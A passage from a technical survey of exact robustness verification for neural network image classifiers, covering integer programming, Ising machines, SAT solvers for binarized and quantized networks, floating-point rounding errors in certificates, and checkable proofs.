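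Earlier integer programs for this problem handled one wrong class at a time, so each digit needed nine programs. Kim and Luedtke first improve the objective by adding binary variables that let the solver choose the wrong class, so one program is enough. On a network with layers of 200 and 100 neurons, this cut the average time from 722 to 111 seconds.

They then fix the stable neurons, which takes no integer programming. Most of their experiments limit the l1 distance, the sum of the changes to all pixels. Every non-zero weight is −1 or +1, so a total change of ε can't move any first-layer sum by more than ε. If a sum is more than ε from its threshold, the neuron's output is constant. The fixed outputs narrow the possible inputs to the second layer, which may fix more neurons there, and so on through the later layers.

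Finally, they look for pairs of neurons that restrict each other. Suppose a layer has five neurons, and two neurons in the next layer, A and B, take all five as inputs. A is active if at least three of the five are active. B has the opposite weights for the first four and the same weight for the fifth. Suppose the method has already shown that the fifth neuron is always inactive. Then A needs three of the first four to be active, while B needs three of them to be inactive. Either can happen, so neither A nor B is stable, but they can't both be active:

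h_A + h_B ≤ 1

In the relaxation, the solver could set the first four neurons to 0.5 and both h_A and h_B to 2/3. The new inequality rules this out.

To check such an inequality, the method sets B to active and solves an integer program for the largest possible sum of A. If that sum is below A's threshold, the inequality is valid. The program needs no big-M constraints, because it covers only the inputs to one layer and what the method has already established about them. Similar checks can show that at least one of two neurons is always active, or that one is active only if the other is.

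There are far too many pairs to check, so the method skips any inequality that a known pattern of outputs violates, tries the most promising ones first, and stops after 100 consecutive failures.

Kim and Luedtke trained nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and selected ten test images for each, one per digit. For each image, they searched for the largest provable ε, doubling or halving the range at each of six steps. They used Gurobi 10.0.3 on a desktop with an Intel i7-10700 processor and 32 GB of memory, and allowed an hour per problem. In the table, "plain" means the single integer program without fixing or pair inequalities. The radii are l1 distances averaged over ten images, and the times are geometric means.

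| Hidden layers | Largest ε, plain | With fixing | With fixing and pairs | Time, plain | With fixing | With fixing and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 29 s | 5.6 s | 7.0 s |
| 300, 200 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 | 780 s | 58 s | 63 s |
| 200, 100, 100 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 | 296 s | 62 s | 30 s |
| 300, 200, 100 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 5.45 | 612 s | 130 s | 56 s |
| 300, 200, 100, 100 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 5.28 | 583 s | 120 s | 36 s |
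| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 | 1,184 s | 276 s | 68 s |

At the largest average radius, 7.35, an attacker can turn seven pixels from black to white or change all 784 by about 0.009 each. With two hidden layers, all of the benefit comes from fixing. The pair inequalities matter in deeper networks, and on the largest one the full method was about 17 times as fast as the plain program.

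On 445 problems from all nine networks, the full method reduced the average time from 212 to 25.5 seconds and solved 431 problems instead of 376. The average number of search nodes fell from about 9,200 to 7, so most of the remaining work is preparing the inequalities. Han and Gómez's cuts raised the average time to 259 seconds.

The gain was smaller for the l-infinity distance, which most other robustness experiments use. Kim and Luedtke tested this distance on only one network, with layers of 200, 100 and 100. The average provable radius rose from 0.026 to 0.032 (about eight grey levels), and the time fell from 99 to 45 seconds. Fixing alone didn't help, probably because every pixel can change by ε, so a first-layer sum can move by up to 784 times as much as under the l1 limit.

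All the methods they compared use integer programming, so the experiments don't show whether it has caught up with SAT solvers on binarized networks.

### Ising machines

An Ising machine is a physical device that searches for a low-energy arrangement of two-valued "spins", which amounts to minimising a quadratic function of binary variables. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to prepare verification problems for these machines.

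The first model is exact for activation functions made up of linear or constant pieces, such as the ReLU and the sign function. It numbers the pieces in binary, so a function with 64 pieces takes 6 binary variables instead of 64. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, this reduces the number of binary variables from 192 to 96, or one per neuron, but Fischetti and Jo's encoding had already achieved that.

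The second model handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid by enclosing them between two staircases. It is only asymptotically complete, meaning that it may return "undecided" with a given number of steps, but sufficiently narrow steps will always give an answer if the true margin isn't exactly zero. Li and colleagues tested it with 2 to 64 steps per neuron on an MNIST network with the same layer sizes, and the share of images it could decide approached 100% as the steps narrowed.

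The Ising machine must also represent real-valued quantities with spins, which uses up its capacity. Li and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the work, much as Narodytska and colleagues' guided search does. The Ising machine selects a linear piece for each neuron, and an ordinary linear program checks whether the combination is feasible and returns a constraint if it isn't. Li and colleagues tested new constraints of this kind on a network with 24 ReLUs and four inputs, using Gurobi in place of the Ising machine. The method was about 13 times as fast overall with these constraints as with the standard ones.

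They ran some problems for small iris-classifying networks on an optical Ising machine. With ReLUs, the problems needed about 200 to 340 spins, and the machine's answers agreed with Gurobi's at every radius. The machine took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds across the ReLU and sigmoid problems, while Gurobi took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds on the ordinary integer programs. None of the main experiments used a binarized network.

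An Ising machine is also a heuristic solver, so even with an exact model, failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists unless another program confirms that the search was complete.

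## Jia and Rinard: a SAT solver built for binarized networks

Narodytska and colleagues used a SAT solver to verify binarized networks, but their method handled only fully connected networks, and encoding a single neuron could take thousands of clauses. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) changes both the solver and the networks. Its solver, MiniSatCS, works directly on each neuron's cardinality constraint, and its training methods keep those constraints short, with low thresholds. The combined system, EEV, produced the first exact l-infinity robustness results for convolutional binarized networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It takes less than 0.2 seconds per image, far less than Xiao and colleagues needed for ReLU networks with the same architectures, although the binarized networks are usually less robust.

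### Two propagation rules

The earlier example neuron outputs true if and only if at least 3 of x₁, not-x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true. A sequential counter turns it into 39 clauses. MiniSatCS stores it as one constraint, linking the output y to the four literals, and counts how many of the literals are true and how many are false so far. It then applies two rules. The first infers inputs from the output:

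- If y is true and one literal is false, the other three must be true.
- If y is false and two literals are true, the other two must be false.

The second infers the output from the inputs:

- If three literals are true, y must be true.
- If two literals are false, y must be false.

Suppose y is true but x₁ and x₃ are both false. The count can no longer reach three, so the solver has a conflict. It writes the reason as an ordinary clause, "not y, or x₁, or x₃", and clause learning continues as usual. The solver writes such clauses only when needed, instead of listing them all in advance.

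Unit propagation on the sequential counter would reach the same conclusions, but only by setting a chain of extra variables, so the advantage of MiniSatCS is a much smaller formula and less bookkeeping. Yang and colleagues later improved on its explanations in their own solver. If y is false and all four literals are true, MiniSatCS includes all four in the conflict clause, although any three would be enough. Their solver includes only three, and the shorter clause rules out more combinations.

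Narodytska and colleagues reduced each pixel to one bit. Jia and Rinard keep more information by rounding each pixel to the nearest multiple of a step s, which is 0.61 for MNIST and 0.064 for CIFAR-10. This leaves three brightness levels on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. Both steps are slightly more than twice the largest perturbation bound ε in the experiments, so a perturbed pixel can take at most two neighbouring levels, and one Boolean variable is enough to encode it.

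The rounding is part of the network, so a proof still covers every real-valued change to the original image. But the rounding also makes the network easier to defend. A black MNIST pixel stays at the lowest level until it brightens by 0.305, so even at ε = 0.3 an attacker can't affect the black background that fills most of each image.

### Sparsity in every layer

Sparse weights shorten the constraints, and Narodytska and colleagues had produced them by zeroing every weight below a threshold. Jia and Rinard found that this works badly for convolutional networks because too few of the zeros end up in the convolutional layers. A fully connected layer holds most of the weights, so it dominates the overall sparsity figure. A convolutional layer has few weights but reuses them at every position in the image, so each non-zero weight adds a literal to many constraints.

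Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight W a second trainable number M. The network uses the sign of W if M is positive and zero otherwise. Training gradually lowers the M's, which removes the less important weights, while the signs of the remaining weights can still change. Methods that zero small weights use one number to determine both a weight's sign and whether to keep it.

They compared the two methods on the small convolutional architecture that Xiao and colleagues had used, which has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. These networks had no robustness training. They ran MiniSatCS on 40 random test images, with a limit of one hour per image. Like the other experiments, this one ran on a workstation with a 24-core AMD Threadripper processor and 128 GB of memory.

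| Dataset and ε | Method | Zero weights, overall | Zero weights, by layer | Test accuracy | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Zeroing small weights | 81% | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 97.59% | 756 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | BinMask | 84% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% | 97.35% | 0.002 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Zeroing small weights | 82% | 16%, 48%, 84%, 23% | 54.78% | 0.267 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | BinMask | 79% | 84%, 85%, 79%, 87% | 55.22% | 0.003 s |

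The mean of 756 seconds is largely due to the 15% of images that timed out, but the median also fell, from 4.3 seconds to 0.002. BinMask alone made little difference on the larger architecture, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Without robustness training, about 70% of the MNIST images timed out with either method.

### Lower thresholds

The large networks were slow because of their thresholds. Suppose a neuron outputs true if at most 50 of its 100 literals are true. The solver can't infer the output until it has set 51 literals to true or 50 to false. If the condition is "at most 5", six true literals are enough to infer that the output is false. If each literal were an independent coin flip, the output would be hardest to predict when the threshold was half the number of literals.

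Jia and Rinard therefore add a penalty of η · max(b − 5, 0) to the training loss for each neuron, where b is the neuron's threshold. The table shows the penalty's effect on large networks with BinMask and adversarial training. The solve times are again from 40 images with a one-hour limit, and the accuracies are from the full test set.

| Dataset and ε | Penalty η | Mean threshold | Mean solve time | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy |
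|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | 89.23% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% | 87.60% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 87.82% | 69.04% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 87.82% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | 15.32% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% | 27.06% | 19.28% |
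| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% | 26.22% | 18.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty made solving almost 500,000 times faster and lowered test accuracy by 2.6 points. The true speedup is larger, because 65% of the runs without the penalty stopped at the time limit.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered test accuracy by almost 19 points, but the network trained without it was barely robust. MiniSatCS proved none of the 40 images robust and timed out on only 5% of them, so the penalty seems to have made the network more robust as well as easier to verify. The weakest penalty would have been enough to make verification fast. Compared with the weakest, the strongest lowered test accuracy by another 5.6 points and raised verified accuracy by 0.8 points, a gain that may be due to chance because Jia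 and Rinard trained each network only once.

### Other solvers on the same networks

Jia and Rinard ran several other solvers on these problems. They had built MiniSatCS by extending the SAT solver MiniSat, so comparing the two is the most direct test of what the extension adds. Z3 is a general SMT solver, and RoundingSat is the inequality-based solver that Yang and colleagues also tested. The table gives mean solve times for 40 images, and an asterisk means some runs reached the one-hour limit.

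| Network | ε | MiniSatCS | MiniSat | Z3 | RoundingSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, BinMask, no robustness training | 0.1 | 0.002 s | 2.2 s | 0.089 s | 0.048 s |
| CIFAR-10, small, zeroed weights, no robustness training | 2/255 | 0.27 s | 327 s* | 412 s* | 0.36 s |
| MNIST, large, zeroed weights and penalty | 0.3 | 0.034 s | 174 s | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| MNIST, large, BinMask and penalty | 0.3 | 0.005 s | 0.24 s | 0.53 s | 0.088 s |
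| CIFAR-10, large, BinMask | 8/255 | 206 s* | out of memory | all timed out | 301 s* |
| CIFAR-10, large, BinMask and penalty | 8/255 | 0.009 s | 0.22 s | 0.77 s | 0.22 s |

MiniSat used sequential counters here. Jia and Rinard also tried it with cardinality networks, an encoding that needs fewer clauses when thresholds are high. With this encoding, MiniSat was faster on one neural network (0.034 seconds instead of 0.060) and slower on another (0.39 instead of 0.24). The mixed result makes sense because the penalty had already lowered the thresholds.

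MiniSatCS was the fastest solver on every network. It was about 5,000 times as fast as MiniSat in the third row, but only 25 to 50 times as fast on the two networks with both BinMask and the penalty. RoundingSat, which also keeps each count as a single constraint, was nearly as fast as MiniSatCS in the second and fifth rows.

Yang and colleagues compared three solvers, which gives a separate estimate of the benefit. With each timeout counted as twice the 500-second limit, their solver averaged 16 seconds, RoundingSat 72 and the clause-based CaDiCaL 478.

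### Keeping PGD effective during training

Adversarial training makes a network robust only if the attack used in training is effective. Jia and Rinard found that networks trained with the usual substitute for the sign function, which has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere, did well against PGD but had low verified accuracy. PGD had stopped working on these networks, much as Galloway and colleagues had warned.

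Jia and Rinard replaced the abrupt cut-off with a smooth slope, 1 − tanh²(αr), where r is the input to the sign function. A larger α makes the slope fall off faster. The adaptive version tries values of α from 0.6 to 3.0 and keeps the one that gives PGD the highest success rate on a sample of training images. In the last ten epochs, they also ran MiniSatCS where PGD had failed and added the adversarial examples it found. This is practical only because each solve takes milliseconds.

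The table compares the methods on the large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

| Slope used in training | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt cut-off | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Smooth, adaptive | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Smooth, adaptive, with solver's examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

Verified accuracy doubled, while PGD accuracy rose by less than four points. With the abrupt cut-off, about half of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example did have one.

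PGD can rank two networks in the wrong order. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a large network trained for ε = 0.1 had a PGD accuracy of 95.47%, compared with 94.82% for one trained for ε = 0.3. But the second network was more robust, with a verified accuracy of 93.71% compared with 91.68% for the first. The same reversal occurred with the small architecture.

### Comparison with ReLU networks

Jia and Rinard compared EEV with the ReLU networks that Xiao and colleagues had trained for fast verification, using the same architectures and the same 120-second limit per solve. Each cell gives the binarized network's figure first, then the ReLU network's. Times are means per image and include preparing the problem.

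| Setting | Size | Total time | Speedup | Verified accuracy | Test accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 / 5.5 s | 338 | 89.29 / 94.33% | 97.44 / 98.68% | 0 / 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 0.11 / 157 s | 1,408 | 91.68 / 95.6% | 97.46 / 98.95% | 0 / 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 / 7.1 s | 488 | 66.42 / 80.68% | 94.31 / 97.33% | 0 / 1.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 0.12 / 204 s | 1,729 | 77.59 / 59.6% | 96.36 / 97.54% | 0 / 24.1% |
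| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 / 66 s | 2,441 | 26.13 / 45.93% | 46.58 / 61.12% | 0 / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 0.18 / 366 s | 2,091 | 30.49 / 41.4% | 47.35 / 61.41% | 0 / 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 / 61 s | 1,855 | 18.93 / 20.27% | 37.75 / 40.45% | 0 / 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 0.18 / 422 s | 2,369 | 22.55 / 19.8% | 35.00 / 42.81% | 0 / 5.4% |

Jia and Rinard took the ReLU figures from the earlier paper, so the hardware differs. Xiao and colleagues used eight 2.2 GHz cores and verified the large networks on only 1,000 images. A newer machine could explain part of the speedup, but not a factor of several hundred.

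The claim that verified accuracy is "comparable" in most cases is more doubtful. The binarized and ReLU networks are within about five points of each other in four of the eight rows. The binarized network is 11 to 20 points behind in three others and 18 points ahead in the remaining one. That lead is misleading, because the solver timed out on 24.1% of the images for the large ReLU network, and the small ReLU network reached 80.68% at the same radius, more than either binarized network.

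It is fairer to compare the best network of each kind in each setting. The binarized networks then trail by about 4 points on MNIST at 0.1, 3 on MNIST at 0.3 and 15 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and lead by about 2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Using the networks trained for larger radii narrows the MNIST gap at 0.1 to 2 points and the CIFAR-10 gap at 2/255 to 14. The binarized network has lower test accuracy in all eight rows. Certified training of ReLU networks has since produced much better results than either.

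EEV can also answer questions that are awkward to pose for a gradient attack. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large MNIST networks into an ensemble that rejects an image unless both give it the same label. To fool the ensemble, an attacker must push both networks to the same wrong class, which is easy to write in clauses. At ε = 0.3, 33.6% of images were misclassified or open to attack for the small network, 22.4% for the large one and 17.2% for the ensemble. Each solve took 0.003 seconds on average. The ensemble classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly, slightly fewer than either network.

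### Where the speedup comes from

Part of the gain comes from the type of network. For the large ReLU network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, computing bounds took 156.7 of the 157 seconds. A binarized network doesn't need this step because a single pass over the weights produces the constraints, and a verifier can reuse most of them for every image. Counting only solver time, EEV was 109 times as fast in this case, compared with 1,408 times when the time for computing bounds is included. ReLU verifiers can also save much of this time by computing bounds with faster methods than MIPVerify's linear programs.

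Binarization and a better solver would not have been enough without the threshold penalty. Without it, MiniSatCS averaged over 40 minutes per image on the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The corresponding ReLU network took 204 seconds, though its time limit was much shorter.

With the penalty, even unmodified MiniSat needed only 0.24 seconds. Including the roughly 0.1 seconds EEV takes to prepare a problem, the total is still several hundred times lower than for the ReLU network. For the large networks, the way the network is trained accounts for most of the improvement and also causes the loss of accuracy. The specialized solver makes solving a further 25 to 50 times faster without affecting the network.

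### Networks with a few bits per weight

Most compressed networks in use store weights and activations in several bits, often eight, rather than one. A verification result for the original real-valued network may not hold for the compressed one, because rounding can create or remove adversarial examples.

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) encodes such a network exactly as an integer program. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of whole numbers, rescales it, rounds it, and clips the result to the range that its bits can represent. Setting the bottom of that range to 0 has the same effect as a ReLU. With 6 bits there are 64 possible outputs, from 0 to 63, and the encoding has a binary variable for each. Exactly one of these variables must be 1. If it is the variable for 3, the rescaled sum must lie between 2.5 and 3.5.

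In their example, one neuron computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 from the inputs 10 and 2, which gives 3.125 and rounds to 3. If each input can change by up to 4 but not fall below 0, interval arithmetic shows that this value stays between −4.1 and 7.9, so the output must be between 0 and 8. Nine binary variables are therefore enough, instead of 64. The binary numbering that Li and colleagues use for Ising machines would be even more compact.

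Zhang and colleagues describe their networks as having 858 to 894 neurons, but this includes 784 input pixels and ten outputs, so the hidden layers have only 64 to 100 neurons in total. The table uses 6-bit MNIST networks to compare QVIP, running Gurobi on a single thread, with an earlier SMT-based verifier by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić. Radii are in grey levels out of 255. The tests ran on a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor with a time limit of two hours per image.

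| Hidden layers | Radius | Solved by SMT | Solved by QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 55% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 81% |
| 64, 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 64, 32 | 4 | 0% | 20% |

On problems both could solve, QVIP was typically about 100 times faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the SMT encoding is slowed by its many if-then-else operations on individual bits. Even so, QVIP failed on most images at a radius of 4 when the network had a second hidden layer of just 32 neurons.

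Networks with 8- or 10-bit weights were easier to verify than those with 4 or 6 bits. For the network with two hidden layers, at a radius of 6 and using 28 threads, QVIP solved 26% of the problems with 4-bit weights, 4% with 6-bit weights, and all of them with 8 or 10 bits, in about a second or less on average. All four versions had a test accuracy of about 97%, but those with more bits were generally more robust. Problems are hardest for QVIP when the radius is close to the point where an image stops being robust, so the more robust networks were probably easier because a radius of 6 was well below that point.

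QVIP's rounding scheme is simpler than the one in common software. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) model PyTorch's scheme, in which each layer has its own scale and its own whole number standing for zero. They also drop QVIP's separate variable for each possible output value. Instead, they require a whole-number variable q to lie within 0.5 of the rescaled sum a, which forces q to be the rounded value (with a tiny constant to settle ties). Big-M constraints handle the clipping.

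Jia and Rinard's verifier, EQV, first tries a gradient attack and a fast incomplete proof, and calls the integer-programming solver only if both fail. They report that this is up to 100 times faster than using the solver alone, and that EQV handles networks more than twice as large as earlier exact methods could.

Another option is to start with a network that is already a Boolean formula. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses networks made of logic gates, which a SAT encoding can translate gate by gate, with no counts to expand. The paper applies this encoding to fairness and to global robustness, which concerns all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one image.

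## Rounding errors and checkable proofs

A complete verifier's guarantee assumes that the network computes with real numbers and that the solver makes no mistakes. But an integer-programming solver rounds its intermediate results and accepts slight violations of the constraints, so its answer can be wrong even for the idealised network. The deployed network also rounds, in ways the encoding omits, so a correct proof about the idealised network may not apply to it.

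### Solver tolerances

An integer-programming solver works in floating point, so it can't force a binary variable to be exactly 0 or 1. It accepts any value within a small distance, called the integrality tolerance, of a whole number.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.00001 and a neuron has the big-M constraint x ≤ 1,000 · (1 − z), where z = 1 means the neuron is inactive. The solver can set z to 0.99999 and treat the neuron as inactive. The constraint then allows an output of 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 instead of 0. A weight of 50 in the next layer turns this into 0.5, which could change the predicted class. If the bound were 3, the output would be at most 0.00003, so tight bounds make the model more accurate as well as faster to solve.

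This error lets the model behave in ways the real network can't, so the solver may return a false adversarial example. Anyone can detect one by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to notice because there is no example to test. If a wrong class can win by at most 0.0000001 but the solver computes the maximum margin as −0.0000001, it wrongly reports that the input is robust.

Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that other researchers had already seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks.

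### The deployed network

In floating point, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and software libraries use whichever order or algorithm is fastest on the hardware. The same weights therefore define a slightly different function on each device.

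Jia and Rinard tested whether such differences can invalidate a certificate. They used MIPVerify to certify images for small convolutional networks, at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and then ran the networks with five convolution implementations that come with PyTorch. They found an adversarial example within ε for 82 of the 320 combinations of certified image and implementation (26%). The rate was 10% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, and they found adversarial examples for all five implementations.

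Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images whose certificates only just held, so these figures don't show how often ordinary certificates fail. The figures also don't separate the solver's errors from the deployed network's. They still matter if an attacker can choose the inputs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues show that someone who designs the network can exploit rounding errors to make its actual robustness differ from what a complete verifier computes.

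An incomplete verifier called CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the 32 borderline versions, all of which MIPVerify had certified. CROWN overestimates what an attacker can do, which leaves some room for rounding errors. But this protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard also obtained a false proof from CROWN on a network designed to produce one.

### Which remedy covers which error

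| Remedy | Solver errors | Deployment errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Often, but no guarantee | Often, but no guarantee | Some robust inputs fail |
| Outward rounding | Yes | Only for the implementation it models | Looser bounds, specialised solver |
| Exact arithmetic | Yes | No | Probably very slow |
| Separately checked proof | Yes | No | Recording and checking the proof |
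| Integer-only network | Only if the solver is exact too | Yes | Often lower accuracy |

The simplest way to leave a margin for rounding error is to verify at ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999. Another is to require the correct class's score to exceed every other score by some minimum amount. Jia and Rinard warn that neither gives a guarantee, because a network's later layers can magnify a tiny rounding error to any size.

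Outward rounding means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With four decimal places, a lower bound of 1/3 becomes 0.3333 and an upper bound of 1/3 becomes 0.3334, so the true value lies in between. Some incomplete verifiers round this way and also account for rounding errors in the deployed network. But their proofs depend on how the network computes its sums, so switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip would invalidate them. Integer-programming solvers with outward rounding also exist, but Jia and Rinard knew of nobody who had applied one to neural networks.

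An exact solver works with fractions. Every floating-point weight can be written exactly as a fraction, but the verifier must also compute its neuron bounds exactly. Even then, the proof applies only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supports it.

Whole-number sums are the same in any order, as long as the numbers fit in memory. Jia and Rinard point out that a network can get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose all activations are multiples of 0.1 and all weights are multiples of 0.01. Every exact sum is then a multiple of 0.001, so if the hardware's error is always below 0.0005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.001 removes it.

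Binarized networks are the extreme case of integer-only networks. The device must use the whole-number thresholds from the encoding, because if it computes batch normalisation in floating point, a neuron very close to its threshold could come out differently. The solver can also still make errors on an integer-only network. QVIP, for example, passes its whole-number networks to Gurobi, which has tolerances.

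### Certified answers for binarized networks

A SAT solver has no tolerances, but it is complicated and can contain bugs. Modern SAT solvers therefore record a proof when they report that a formula has no solution, and a separate, simpler program checks it. MiniSatCS can't record such a proof because the standard proof formats have no step for its cardinality constraints. Yang and colleagues filled this gap with a new proof format, a checker and a solver called CryptoMiniSat-BNN.

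Like MiniSatCS, their solver stores each neuron as one constraint and draws conclusions by counting. It keeps separate counts of the literals that are true and those with no value yet. Without proof recording, their solver was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Both solved all 960 problems in a robustness benchmark. Their solver took at most 75 seconds on any problem, while MiniSatCS took up to 309.

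The proof is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction. Each new clause must follow either from earlier clauses by unit propagation or from a single neuron's constraint. Take the earlier neuron, whose output y is true if and only if at least 3 of x₁, not-x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true. Suppose the formula also requires y to be false, x₁ and x₃ to be true, and "not x₂, or x₄". A proof that this is impossible has three steps:

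1. From the neuron and "not y", derive "not x₁, or x₂, or not x₃". Since x₁ and x₃ are true, x₂ must be true.
2. From "not x₂, or x₄", derive x₄.
3. From the neuron and "not y", derive "not x₁, or not x₃, or not x₄". All three parts are false, which is a contradiction.

To check step 1, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, which makes x₁ and x₃ true and x₂ false. Three of the neuron's literals are then true, so y would have to be true, but the formula requires y to be false. This contradiction shows that the clause is valid.

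The solver records a clause from a neuron only if it uses that clause to analyse a conflict, which keeps the proof short. Yang and colleagues had to switch off a few of the solver's simplification techniques because the proof format can't express them.

A second program adds the earlier clauses that each step depends on, and a third, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks the result. Users need to trust only the third, because it checks every step. Yang and colleagues formally verified this checker down to its machine code. But the proof starts from the formula, so the checker would not detect a mistake in translating the network into that formula.

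Their comparison with CaDiCaL and RoundingSat measured checking as well as solving. It used the benchmark's 125 problems with no adversarial example. The perturbation limit was the number of input bits that could flip. Each program had 500 seconds on a machine with AMD EPYC processors.

| Solver and checker | Solved | Solved and checked | Average time, solving | Average time, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
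| CaDiCaL, cake_lpr | 77 | 77 | 478 s | 874 s |
| RoundingSat, VeriPB | 123 | 67 | 72 s | 1,068 s |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN, cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 | 16 s | 60 s |

The averages count each unfinished problem as twice the time limit, so the values in the last column of the first two rows are mostly penalties. On problems that both systems certified, the new system was 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL with its checker and 18 times as fast as RoundingSat with VeriPB. Yang and colleagues didn't use VeriPB's formally verified checker, so the RoundingSat results also have a weaker guarantee.

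Allowing for the one unfinished problem, checking seems to have taken about half a minute per problem on average, longer than solving. Recording the proofs probably also slows the solver. It took about 2,000 seconds on the 125 problems alone when recording proofs, compared with roughly 1,000 seconds (about 1 second each) on all 960 problems without them.

The checks exposed a bug during development. When a neuron's output was false, the solver rewrote the constraint by negating its literals, but it did not update the records it used to adjust the counters. It therefore drew wrong conclusions from some neurons. Yang and colleagues say that this error would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

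They also certify estimates of how many adversarial examples exist. Their program adds random constraints, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If 20 remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 20 × 2¹⁰, or 20,480. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The certificate records how many constraints the program added and which solutions remained. To check it, another program confirms that these solutions are valid, runs CryptoMiniSat-BNN to prove that there are no others, and uses cake_xlrup-BNN to check that proof.

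With 5,000 seconds per program, the system certified estimates for 827 of the 960 problems. An earlier system that encodes the network in clauses produced estimates for 663 but certified only 41. Its certificates had to list the values of all the extra variables in the encoding, which made most of them too large to check in time.

### Proofs from ReLU verifiers

A ReLU verifier's proof has to cover arithmetic as well as logic. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the Marabou verifier to produce proofs, which they believed no neural network verifier had done before.

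Their example is a chain of two ReLUs. The inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the second computes y = max(0, −2h), and the question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree of cases:

- If the first neuron is inactive, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0. But it must be at least 0.25.
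- If both are active, −2(x₁ − x₂) must be at least 0. But it is at most −2.

Each case ends with a set of linear constraints that cannot all be satisfied. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that some multipliers combine such constraints into an obvious contradiction. The proof records these multipliers, so the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

Bound tightening complicates this, because Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds that the final contradiction doesn't depend on. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only one set of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update them as the bounds change. Some conclusions also depend on the ReLU. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its sum is at most 5. The proof records these steps separately, each with the rule that justifies it.

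They tested this on the 45 collision-avoidance networks with four properties each. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 queries had no solution. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. These experiments ran with some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off because the proofs did not yet support them, so the full overhead may be higher. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so checking them would not catch an error there.

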